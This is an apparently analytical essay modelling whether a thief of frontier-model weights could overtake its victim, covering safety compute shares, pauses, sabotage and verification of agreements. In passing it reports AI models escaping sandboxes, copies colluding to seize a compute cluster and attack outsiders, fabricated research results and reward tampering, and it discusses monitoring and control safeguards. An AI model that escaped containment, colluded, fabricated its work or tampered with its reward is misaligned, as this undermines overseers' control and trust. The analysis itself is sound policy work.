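The best public figure for a developer's total safety effort is also fairly small. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week at one company, and it depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

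*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing power. It assigns 64 percent to research on making models more capable and 4 percent to other research, including safety, so other research is again about 6 percent of all research computing. Another 4 percent runs the filters on customers' requests. A thief without customers would not need those filters, but that saving is part of the advantage of having no customers, and counting it again here would exaggerate the thief's speed.

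OpenAI promised much more in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team. The team would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the amount would soon have become a small share of its total computing power. By OpenAI's figures, its data-centre capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity was about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity.

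*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, a thief that skipped the monitoring could do 1.2 times as much research with the same chips. The gain is probably smaller at present, because the monitors presumably watch AI agents rather than every experiment. AI-led research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the July week. An extra 20 percent on that part alone would add 2.4 percent to the total, and this overhead would rise as agents did more of the work.

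Some people want developers to devote far more to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models would take more than two years to reach that score at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The proposal bases its figure on nuclear plants, which often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety. This analogy is weak evidence of how much AI safety research would be useful, but the figure shows what some advocates consider a modest demand.

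If the victim spends a share *s* of its research compute on safety and the thief spends none, the thief's relative speed rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^a,

where *a* is the exponent on research compute. The table gives the factor for exponents of 0.5 and 1.

| Victim's research compute spent on safety | Thief's gain if a is 0.5 | Thief's gain if a is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent, Anthropic's estimate | 1.03 | 1.06 |
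| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 20 percent | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 25 percent | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 50 percent | 1.41 | 2.00 |

If the victim devoted the same share of its research compute to safety as Anthropic does, a thief with a fifth of the victim's chips could skip that work and go from 0.20 to 0.21 times the victim's speed, or from 0.45 to 0.46, depending on the exponent. The thief would be faster than the victim only if the victim devoted more than 80 percent of its research compute to safety, whatever the exponent.

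The saving could matter more to a thief that already had as many chips as its victim. In the earlier example, a thief two months behind a victim eight months from the finish had to work more than 1.25 times as fast as the victim to finish first. With equal chips and no other advantage, skipping safety work would make the thief fast enough only if the victim spent more than 20 percent of its research compute on safety, assuming an exponent of 1, or more than 36 percent, assuming an exponent of 0.5. No developer seems to spend close to that much.

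A victim could also do more safety work without slowing its other research by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company near the end of a race and compares taking chips from customers with taking them from other researchers. Only the second delays new capabilities. In the main example, a company that would have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed lowers it to 51 percent with customers' chips alone. The best rule Gan tested that also cut other research lowered the chance by only about one more percentage point.

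Those probabilities are assumptions fed through a simplified model, so they don't show how much a real company could improve safety. But the point about timing doesn't depend on them. A victim whose safety measures reduced its sales without slowing its research would give the thief no advantage in research speed, at least until the lost revenue reduced the victim's supply of chips.

### Why delay costs more as research speeds up

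Diverting computing power to safety slows the victim's research less than proportionally if the exponent on computing power is below 1. Pausing research slows it in full proportion to the time lost, because a laboratory makes no progress during a pause, however many chips it owns. If the victim works for *T* days on each model and then stops for *h* days of checks, a thief that skips the checks gains a speed advantage of (T + h) / T.

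| Working time on each model | One day of checks | One week of checks | One month of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 1 month | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 1 week | 1.14 | 2.00 | 5.29 |

A week of checks adds little time when each model takes four months to develop. If automated research cut development to a week, a thief who skipped the same checks would move twice as fast as the victim. These are upper limits on the thief's advantage, since the victim's staff could keep using the previous model while they waited for approval of the next.

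How much progress a developer loses by waiting depends on how much AI already speeds up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best-informed outside estimate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR concluded that AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times. At 1.9 times, staff would lose about two weeks of progress if they went a month without any AI. At the multiplier of 25 in *AI 2027*, they would lose nearly the whole month. They would lose less if only the newest model were held back, because they could still use the one before it.

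Some researchers also want stricter checks when AI development is automated. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) held a two-day workshop with 20 experts and, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed safeguards for a company whose AI agents do most of its research and engineering. People at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even when AI does that work. They should be able to detect agents that use chips for unauthorised purposes, and should shut agents down if necessary. The company should also warn its government quickly of catastrophic risks and protect its software against the most capable attackers.

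Requiring people to understand the results could become the slowest of these precautions. AI can write and run tests, so testing can speed up along with the rest of research. But Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to let AI systems assess evidence of safety without a compelling reason to trust them. If people have to read and understand the results, their reading speed limits how fast the company can safely go, even if it adds more chips. A thief could avoid that limit by letting the stolen model approve its own work, but would risk losing control of the model.

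Some developers may already be near the point where these safeguards should apply. Clymer and colleagues put that point where a laboratory would suffer more from losing its AI agents than from laying off half its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.9, as METR estimates, losing it would cut that pace by 47 percent. Losing half the technical staff might do about as much damage, or somewhat less if researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

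Anthropic has been slower to conclude that its models have reached its own threshold for automated research, which it describes in Mythos Preview's system card as two years of progress compressed into one. In September, it judged Fable 5.1 to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the full threshold.

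Even if Anthropic changed its mind, it would not have to stop, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows it to find that a model has crossed a threshold and that its precautions are already good enough. A thief would therefore save little time by skipping what current safety frameworks require. It would save more if developers adopted new rules or decided to slow down altogether.

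### Safety work that makes research faster

Some of the work a thief might skip would have saved at least as much time as it took. An automated researcher that cheats or invents results wastes experiments, and the people or models that rely on those results waste more. In the early tests, Mythos Preview sometimes fabricated steps it claimed to have completed, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The models in Epoch AI's research test reported lucky training runs as real improvements. A laboratory that used such models without checking them could spend weeks building on a false finding.

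Anthropic's freeze on practice tasks was safety work that probably improved the product too. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in its training mix, ranging from broken software to scoring that a model could cheat. These faults waste training time and teach the model bad habits.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on, to see how bad the habits could become. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Production models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. An automated researcher that alters its own score is of little use for finding out which training method works better. But Anthropic trained this model on its worst tasks, so the experiment shows what could go wrong rather than what an ordinary careless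 laboratory would get.

If the thief saves a share *s* of its research compute by skipping safety work but loses an extra share *w* to unreliable results, its useful research compute is (1 − w) / (1 − s) times what it would have been if the thief had worked as the victim does. A thief that saves 10 percent and wastes an extra 10 percent gains nothing. One that saves 6 percent and wastes an extra 20 percent has about 85 percent as much useful compute.

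At first the thief can avoid this trade-off, because the victim's alignment training has already made the stolen model a fairly reliable researcher. But the thief has to train a successor to overtake its victim, and the benefit then fades because careless training could undo the victim's alignment work.

A sensible thief would therefore keep fixing practice tasks and checking results, because both help its research. It would drop work that protects other people, such as testing whether its models can help with biological weapons. It might also stop searching for hidden goals in its models, because that search may show no benefit until something goes badly wrong. So the 6 percent that Anthropic spends probably overstates what a competent thief could save. If half of that work also made research more productive, the thief would save only 3 percent and gain a factor of at most 1.03.

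### Safety work at likely thieves

Chinese developers seem to have less safety work to cut. Based on their visits to the Shanghai AI conference in July, Graylin and colleagues report that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority. The rules mostly concern information security and political content. The laboratories largely did not prioritize the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. Several people at the conference argued that American chip controls make this worse, because laboratories with too little computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly.

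These impressions come from conversations at one event, and no Chinese developer appears to have published a figure for safety work like Anthropic's. If a Chinese company spent 2 percent of its research compute on safety both before and after a theft, its lower safety spending would give it an advantage of at most a factor of 1.04 over a victim that spends 6 percent. Dropping the remaining 2 percent would add only a little more.

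Ignoring China's content rules would save a secret project even less time. Although developers told Graylin that they find the existing constraints burdensome, the rules focus on what models produce for the public. A state project with no public product could ignore most of them, but they delay release more than research.

China has people who could test a stolen model properly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution that also trains its own models, runs an evaluation system with hundreds of benchmarks and studies how AI agents behave. A Beijing institute has developed tests for catastrophic risks. Researchers from the Shanghai laboratory and two leading Chinese universities also helped write the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues proposed. But there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release,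 or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve that model.

A government that stole an American model might want these evaluators' help more than a private company would. Its officials would not know exactly how the developer had trained the model, or whether the model would work faithfully for new owners. The early version of Mythos Preview refused to help steal weights even when testers pressed it. A thief with the weights could probably train such refusals away, but would then want to check that the training had not damaged the model's research ability. These checks would delay the thief, but not the victim, when the stolen copy is most valuable.

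A rival American company would gain little or nothing this way. It faces the same state laws as its victim, and its customers, investors and employees would notice if it abandoned its safety policies. OpenAI may even use a larger share of its research compute for its new monitoring than Anthropic uses for its whole safety programme. If OpenAI stole Anthropic's model and kept its own rules, it might do less research per chip than Anthropic.

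## What happens if the victim slows down

A thief gains ground whenever its victim slows down, even if the thief gets no new chips or skills. If the victim works at half its normal pace, the thief's relative speed doubles. If the victim stops, even a very slow thief eventually catches up. Skipping safety work gives a thief only a small advantage at present, but it could gain a large one if the victim halted for a long time.

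### What could make a developer stop

A developer might stop because its own model has done something alarming. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. IFP says several copies of OpenAI's unreleased models worked together in July to break out of a sandbox, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside organisations. OpenAI could still shut the models down because they were running on its own servers.

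More halts of this kind are plausible. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

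The developer's research slows only if the developer stops training models or using them internally. Withholding a model from the public would not slow research, but it would make the weights more tempting to steal, because a rival would have no other way to benefit from the model.

Anthropic has begun to accept such delays. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If each model takes four months to develop, that wait raises a thief's relative speed by at most 12 percent. If automation cut development to a month, the increase could reach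 47 percent.

An agreement or a law could also slow the victim. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning to limit the speed of automated AI research. The signers include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who would have to carry out any slowdown. They wanted the option to slow down later, rather than an immediate slowdown, and they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

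Company leaders have since become more specific. Amodei wants a "speed limit". In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing and said it would be worth the drawbacks (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). In November, Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, with new safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

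IFP's proposal to shift resources away from automated research is more conditional, because it would apply only above a defined threshold of severe risk. One possible threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

A limit on the speed of AI development could let a thief overtake the victim if it bound only the victim, but not if both obeyed it. If both would otherwise exceed the limit, they would move at the same speed and the gap between them would stay the same. If only the victim would otherwise exceed it, the limit would help the thief keep up, but the thief would still be no faster than the victim. Under a limit on capability, the thief could catch up once the victim reached the ceiling, but could pass the victim only by breaking the limit.

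Security measures after a theft would slow the victim too. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays, Aschenbrenner uses a 10 percent slowdown as an illustration, and argues that American developers would be better off accepting it than having everything stolen. His proposed measures include data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive vetting, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He expects these measures to slow a developer much more if it has to introduce them suddenly, as a victim would after a theft.

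If security measures slowed the victim by 10 percent, the thief's relative speed would rise by 11 percent, but the measures could still lower it overall by limiting what the thief can copy. In the earlier example, a thief whose own research ran at 0.4 times the victim's speed reached 1.2 times by also copying all the victim's discoveries. If the new measures stopped that copying, the thief's relative speed would fall from 1.2 to about 0.44, including the effect of the victim's slowdown.

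Public anger would probably take longer to slow the victim down. IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Dozens of projects, at least, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, and several senators have proposed national moratoriums. Such measures would mainly reduce the victim's future supply of chips. If the victim's research compute stayed flat for a year while the thief's doubled, the thief's speed relative to the victim's would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2. A lawsuit could slow the victim much sooner if a court ordered the developer to stop training.

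### How long the victim can stop

The formula for finishing first can include a pause. Suppose the victim stops for P months before it reaches the finish line and then resumes at its normal speed. It needs P + D months in total, while the thief needs (D + G) / r months. The victim still finishes first if

P < (D + G) / r − D.

Here *r* is the thief's speed divided by the victim's normal speed. When the thief is two months behind and the victim is eight months from the finish, the victim can stop for up to 12 months without being overtaken if *r* is 0.5. That falls to about three months if *r* is 0.9 and two months if *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.25, the victim has no time to stop.

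If both speeds stay constant, the victim can pause for just as long later as it can now, so it doesn't lose its chance to pause by waiting for a clear warning sign. Suppose the thief is half as fast and the victim works for six months before stopping. The victim is then two months from the finish. The thief is five months behind at the victim's speed, so it needs another 14 months at its own. The victim can therefore still pause for 12 months without the thief finishing first.

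The victim could also slow down without stopping. It still finishes first if it runs at more than rD / (D + G) of its normal speed for the rest of the race. In the same example, that threshold is 40 percent if the thief is half as fast, 72 percent if *r* is 0.9, and 80 percent if the speeds are equal. In all three cases, the victim would still finish first if security slowed it by Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 percent.

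A lead in computing power buys more time than a lead in months because it keeps working throughout the race. The longest safe pause is the sum of two parts:

G / r + D × (1 / r − 1).

The victim can pause for as long as the thief needs to cover the gap, plus the extra time the thief needs for the remaining distance because it is slower. If their speeds are equal, a two-month lead allows a two-month pause. If the thief is half as fast, covering that gap takes four months and its slower progress afterward adds eight, so the victim can pause for 12 months. With no advantage in speed, the victim would need a 12-month lead to pause for that long.

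IFP's estimates seem to point the other way. IFP estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of about eight months, and that a hundredfold advantage would add only several months more. But those figures assume that the follower keeps learning from leaders who are still advancing. If all the leading developers stopped, the follower would soon have nothing new to copy and would depend on its own research, for which it has few chips. If only one stopped, the follower could keep learning from the others.

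If only one company pauses, a domestic rival may overtake it before a thief does. A rival that is one month behind and equally fast would take the lead if the company paused for more than a month, however slow the thief was. The long pauses that the formula allows against a slow thief are therefore mostly an option for a country whose developers all pause together.

The formula also leaves out changes during the pause. The thief's research may accelerate as it builds better models, while the victim still has its old ones. That would shorten the safe pause. But a victim that still serves customers can keep buying chips, so its research may be faster after the pause than before.

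### What a theft does to that time

A theft immediately shortens the developer's lead. The table shows the longest safe pause for a developer with an eight-month lead, which is roughly IFP's estimate of the American lead, and for a developer whose lead has been cut to two months by a theft.

| Thief's relative speed | 8 months ahead, 8 from the finish | 2 months ahead, 8 from the finish | 2 months ahead, 3 from the finish |
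|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 months | 42 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 9.8 months | 3.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 0.3 months | 1.2 months |

Each month that the theft takes off the gap shortens the victim's longest safe pause by 1/*r* months. The pause shrinks further if the thief had no automated researcher before, because the stolen model also speeds up its research, which raises *r*. If the theft closes six months of the gap and raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.5, the longest safe pause falls from six years to one.

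The victim won't know *r* exactly, so a cautious victim will stop for less time than its best estimate allows. Suppose it thinks the thief is probably half as fast, but sees a 10 percent chance that *r* is 0.9 or more. If it will accept at most a 10 percent risk of losing, it can stop for about three months, rather than the 12 its best estimate would allow. In the case of X and Y, the same kind of doubt could have eliminated a pause that the central estimates put at 32 months.

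Better intelligence about the thief would let the victim stop for longer. IFP wants American agencies to study the executives, researchers and computer systems of Chinese developers, and to track where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips. This intelligence would also reduce the opposite danger, that the victim doesn't know about the theft. If the thief were half as fast as the victim, a victim that believed it was still eight months ahead would think it could safely stop for up to 24 months, when it could safely stop for only 12.

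### Speeding up

The victim might respond to a theft by working faster. Apart from pooling other companies' chips, moving its own chips from serving customers to research would help the most. If the thief's relative speed is 0.9 and the victim doubles its research compute, the longest safe pause in the main example rises from about three months to between 5.5 and 7 months. The victim could therefore speed up at first and pause later, when it knows more about the risks.

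Giving up safety work would gain the victim little time. If the victim spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, abandoning all of it would add at most two weeks to the safe pause. It would also leave nobody working on the problems that a pause is meant to solve. Hurrying is also risky because the victim would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and have less time to notice warning signs.

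### Sabotage

The victim could instead try to slow the thief down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage and move to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Stealing weights is one of the steps in this escalation, so a thief might see the theft itself as a way to restrain its victim.

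If sabotage slowed the thief by a quarter, a relative speed of 0.9 would fall to about 0.68, and the victim could safely pause for nearly seven months instead of three. But the thief could retaliate. If both sides slowed by a quarter, the relative speed would stay at 0.9. Everything would take a third longer, so the safe pause would grow only to about four months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about deterrence in general, which slows both sides when a racer wants to slow only its opponent.

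Mutual slowing could still be useful if the victim cares more about gaining time for safety than about keeping its lead, but it may not be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that for stability, each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. After a theft, the victim might not know where the thief was running the model, especially if the project was spread over many ordinary data centres. The thief would also have the stolen model to help with cyber defence and retaliation.

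*Against racing to AGI* questions whether cyberattacks would do much against a large project backed by a state's resources. If both sides' defences could stop every form of sabotage short of a missile strike, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. A victim considering sabotage would have to decide whether a few more months of safe pause were worth the risk of war.

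### An agreement with the thief

The two sides could agree to stop together, which would freeze the gap, or to accept the same speed limit. Either would protect the victim's lead better than stopping alone, if the thief kept its promise. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary moratoriums can work between rival powers. IFP is more hopeful, but thinks agreements need much better ways to check how each side uses its chips.

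Several methods of checking compliance are under development. A power meter might distinguish training from inference, because large training runs draw power in coordinated peaks. Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. None of these methods is mature, and IFP says that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem.

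Running AI researchers is inference, and so is serving customers, so a power meter may not be enough to tell them apart. A thief would also have to either declare the stolen model, which would admit the theft, or hide it and break the agreement from the start.

The pause formula gives a rough idea of how good the checks must be. If the victim stops and the thief secretly continues at 0.9 times the victim's normal speed, the victim has about three months to discover this and resume. If the thief can hide only a fifth of its chips, its secret project moves at 0.18 to 0.40 times the victim's normal speed, and the victim has 17 to 48 months. So inspectors only need to make large-scale cheating impossible to hide for more than a few months, which seems far more achievable than finding every hidden chip.

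Domestic rules are easier to enforce, because a government can inspect its own companies and take them to court. But Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (a shorter version of the IFP proposal) that rules on American companies alone could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The size of the disadvantage depends on *r*. A rule that delayed American developers by two months would not let a thief half as fast overtake them, but it could if the thief was faster than they were.

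### Whether fear of being overtaken is a reason to keep going

The main argument for not slowing down comes from Aschenbrenner, who suggests in *Situational Awareness* that even a lead of months on superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage, and that China might skip precautions to get it. A victim that paused could therefore let a less careful developer take the lead without making anyone safer. The pause might also achieve little. According to Mills, researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and nobody can promise that several more months would be enough.

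This argument is strong if the thief is nearly as fast as the victim and both are close to the finish, but much weaker if the thief has a fifth of the victim's research compute. If such a thief were equally skilled and two months behind, a victim eight months from the finish could stop for 14 to 42 months and still finish first. A developer that refused to stop for even one month because of this thief would give up most of the benefit of its lead. IFP values a lead largely because it gives the United States time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

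Keeping up the pace may also fail to protect the lead, because a victim that has not fixed the weakness the thief used could soon have its next model stolen too. Aschenbrenner recognises this problem when he warns against leaving security too late, so his argument for urgency also supports stopping long enough to secure the weights.

If a six-week delay like Anthropic's stopped all of the victim's research, a thief working at 0.5 to 1 times the victim's speed would gain about 0.7 to 1.4 months. If a theft would cut the victim's lead from eight months to two, the delay preserves more of the lead on average as long as it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 12 to 23 percentage points. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, so six weeks of work may not reduce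 the risk by that much against a determined state. But Anthropic was also working on alignment, and much of its research could continue while pre-training waited, so the delay probably set it back by less than this estimate assumes.

Fear of being overtaken can also be self-fulfilling. If each side speeds up because it expects the other to, both have less time for safety and neither gains an advantage. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a leading competitor asking for a way out of this position. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep going, and Mills reports that some employees fear their executives will choose profits over safety. So if a company that would lose money by stopping warns about China, the warning needs to be supported by figures on how fast the thief could progress.

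Better security could encourage racing. If a thief can copy the winner's model within weeks, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing does little lasting harm. Once the weights are safe, the winner can keep its lead, so each side has more reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security that could withstand a superpower is implausible, and that pursuing it would probably raise the risk of escalation. A state that could no longer steal or sabotage its rival's AI might consider a physical attack.

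The argument about incentives assumes that a stolen copy would restore the balance. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage within weeks, a theft may come too late to do that, and both sides already have a strong reason to race however good the security is. Weak security also adds to the pressure to race, because a developer that expects to be robbed can't count on keeping enough of a lead to stop safely. Strong security would probably make countries more eager to enter the race but give the leader more freedom to slow down near the end. Strong security would reassure the trailing side only if that side could see that the leader was using its extra time for safety.

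## How large the advantages must be in combination

A thief might have no customers, do no safety work, and face a victim that is slowing down, all at once. Each of these advantages multiplies the thief's relative speed, so a single calculation can combine them. The example here uses round numbers to show how the advantages interact, and isn't a forecast.

Suppose the victim has four times as many chips as the thief. It uses half of them to serve customers and spends a tenth of the rest on safety, while the thief uses all its chips for research. The victim then has 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the thief's research compute. Suppose the victim also slows to half its normal pace. The table shows the thief's relative speed, *r*, after each step, with the exponent on research compute set to 1 and to 0.5.

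| Step | r if a is 1 | r if a is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has four times as many chips | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| It uses half of them for customers | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| It spends a tenth of the rest on safety | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| It works at half speed | 1.11 | 1.49 |

If the thief is two months behind and the victim is eight months of normal work from the finish, *r* has to exceed 1.25 for the thief to win. With an exponent of 1, the thief narrowly loses, because it needs 18 months to finish and the victim, working at half speed, needs 16. With an exponent of 0.5, the thief finishes in a little over 13 months and wins. The thief wins if the exponent is below about 0.8, which is in the middle of the plausible range.

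If the exponent is 1, the number of chips affects the result most. Giving the thief as many chips as the victim would multiply *r* by four, while having no customers to serve or facing a victim at half speed would each double it. Skipping safety work would add 11 percent. If the exponent is 0.5, equal chips and a victim at half speed would each double *r*. A victim that stopped completely would help the thief more than anything else, but only until it started again.

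Without any slowdown, the thief in this example would win only if the victim had less than about 1.4 to 1.8 times as many chips. American policy could greatly change the actual ratio. Astral Codex Ten cites projections that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. These ratios cover only new chips and compare whole countries, so China could do much better against a single American company. By comparison, the same essay estimates the cost of safety laws at 1 or 2 percent.

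### Five possible thieves

The next table applies the method to more realistic cases. In each one, the thief starts two months behind and the victim is eight months of normal work from the finish.

In the three Chinese cases, the victim is OpenAI. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI imply that it will have 7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. It uses half of them to serve customers, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and 6 percent of the rest for safety work, which was Anthropic's share in one week of July. China has 4.6 million, a generous estimate that includes 1 million abroad. The pool contains only the chips inside China and loses a fifth of their computing power because they come from different makers. The Chinese thieves have no customers and do no safety work.

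| Thief | Relative speed | Thief finishes in | Victim finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company with a fifth of China's chips | 0.28 to 0.53 | 19 to 36 months | 8 months |
| A Chinese state project with all the chips inside China | 0.88 to 0.94 | about 11 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI, stealing from Anthropic | 1.1 to 1.2 | 8.3 to 9.1 months | 8 months |
| A slower thief that can still see the victim's research | 1.04 to 1.2 | 8.3 to 9.6 months | 8 months |
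| The Chinese state project, with OpenAI at half speed | 1.8 to 1.9 | about 11 months | 16 months |

The thief wins only if it is a state project and its victim is slow. It would win even if merging the companies halved its pace for three months, since that would delay it by only about six weeks. But OpenAI would have to stay at half speed for most of the race. If it returned to full speed after five to seven months, it would still finish first.

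The OpenAI and Anthropic case uses estimates of their research compute at the end of 2025 and assumes that both companies keep serving customers and doing safety work. OpenAI loses by about a month at most. If it started only one month behind, which seems plausible for a close competitor, it would win with an exponent of 1 and narrowly lose with an exponent of 0.5. This case is the most sensitive to recent changes, because the two companies are forecast to have similar amounts of electrical power at the end of 2026.

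The table overstates how well the thief does when it can still see the victim's research. Its speed of 1.04 to 1.2 measures only how fast it accumulates discoveries, and leaves out its shortage of training chips and the delay in using what it copies.

### Counting advantages and multiplying them

Someone who only counts the thief's advantages will overestimate its chances. A thief that starts at a quarter of the victim's speed needs advantages that multiply to more than 5 to exceed 1.25 times the victim's speed. In the opening example, its three advantages multiply to only 4.4 if the exponent is 1. Five advantages of 10 percent each would raise its speed only from 0.25 to 0.40 times the victim's.

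Advantages that are too small on their own can be enough together, so judging each one separately underestimates the thief. With pooling alone, the Chinese project is still slower than OpenAI at its normal pace. If OpenAI slows down but China doesn't pool, the company with a fifth of China's chips would have a relative speed of 0.56 to 1.06, which isn't enough. China wins easily with both pooling and a slowdown.

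Small advantages can also matter when a thief is already close to the threshold. A thief with a relative speed of 1.2 would lose in these examples, but it could raise its speed to between 1.24 and 1.28 by skipping the safety work that takes 6 percent of its victim's research compute. Similarly, if the ten costs of 10 percent that Astral Codex Ten considers multiplied instead of adding, they would make training 2.6 times as expensive instead of twice, and cut a tenfold American advantage to less than fourfold.

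Multiplying two advantages together exaggerates the thief's speed if both involve the same chips. For example, if the victim moves chips from research to serving customers, its research slows down. The victim's smaller research share and its slower pace are a single advantage for the thief.

### The critics' case

Critics object that too many things would have to go right for the thief, and that failing at any one of them could be enough to lose. The thief would have to steal a model that can do most AI research, gather enough chips, avoid provoking an effective response, and do all this before the victim finished.

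AI Futures Project concluded that China would not overtake America, even with several assumptions in China's favour. It assumed that Washington would enforce its chip controls poorly, that China would pool almost all its computing power by 2027, and that America would barely pool its own. China's project would then have 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power, and the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent. Relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American advantage.

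The forecasters may also have overestimated China's share of the world's chips. They put it at 15 percent in 2024, while Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, though that figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. But their conclusion depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. They agree that China would be in a strong position if it happened in the 2030s, when China could make more of its own chips.

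Others emphasise the same obstacles. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, concluded that to lead the world in AI by 2030, China would probably have to overcome problems with computing power, chip manufacturing and the spread of AI through its economy. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking leaders such as OpenAI within three to five years at less than 20 percent. One speaker suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic". Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said China's biggest disadvantage was the scale of American computing power.

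These speakers know the Chinese industry well, so their pessimism is good evidence about ordinary competition. It is weaker evidence about a race after a theft, since they presumably weren't assuming that a Chinese company would obtain an American automated researcher.

Forecasters are much more confident that China will catch up. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the level of Anthropic's Fable models, by March 2027. But American models will have improved by then, so a Chinese developer could reach that score and still be behind.

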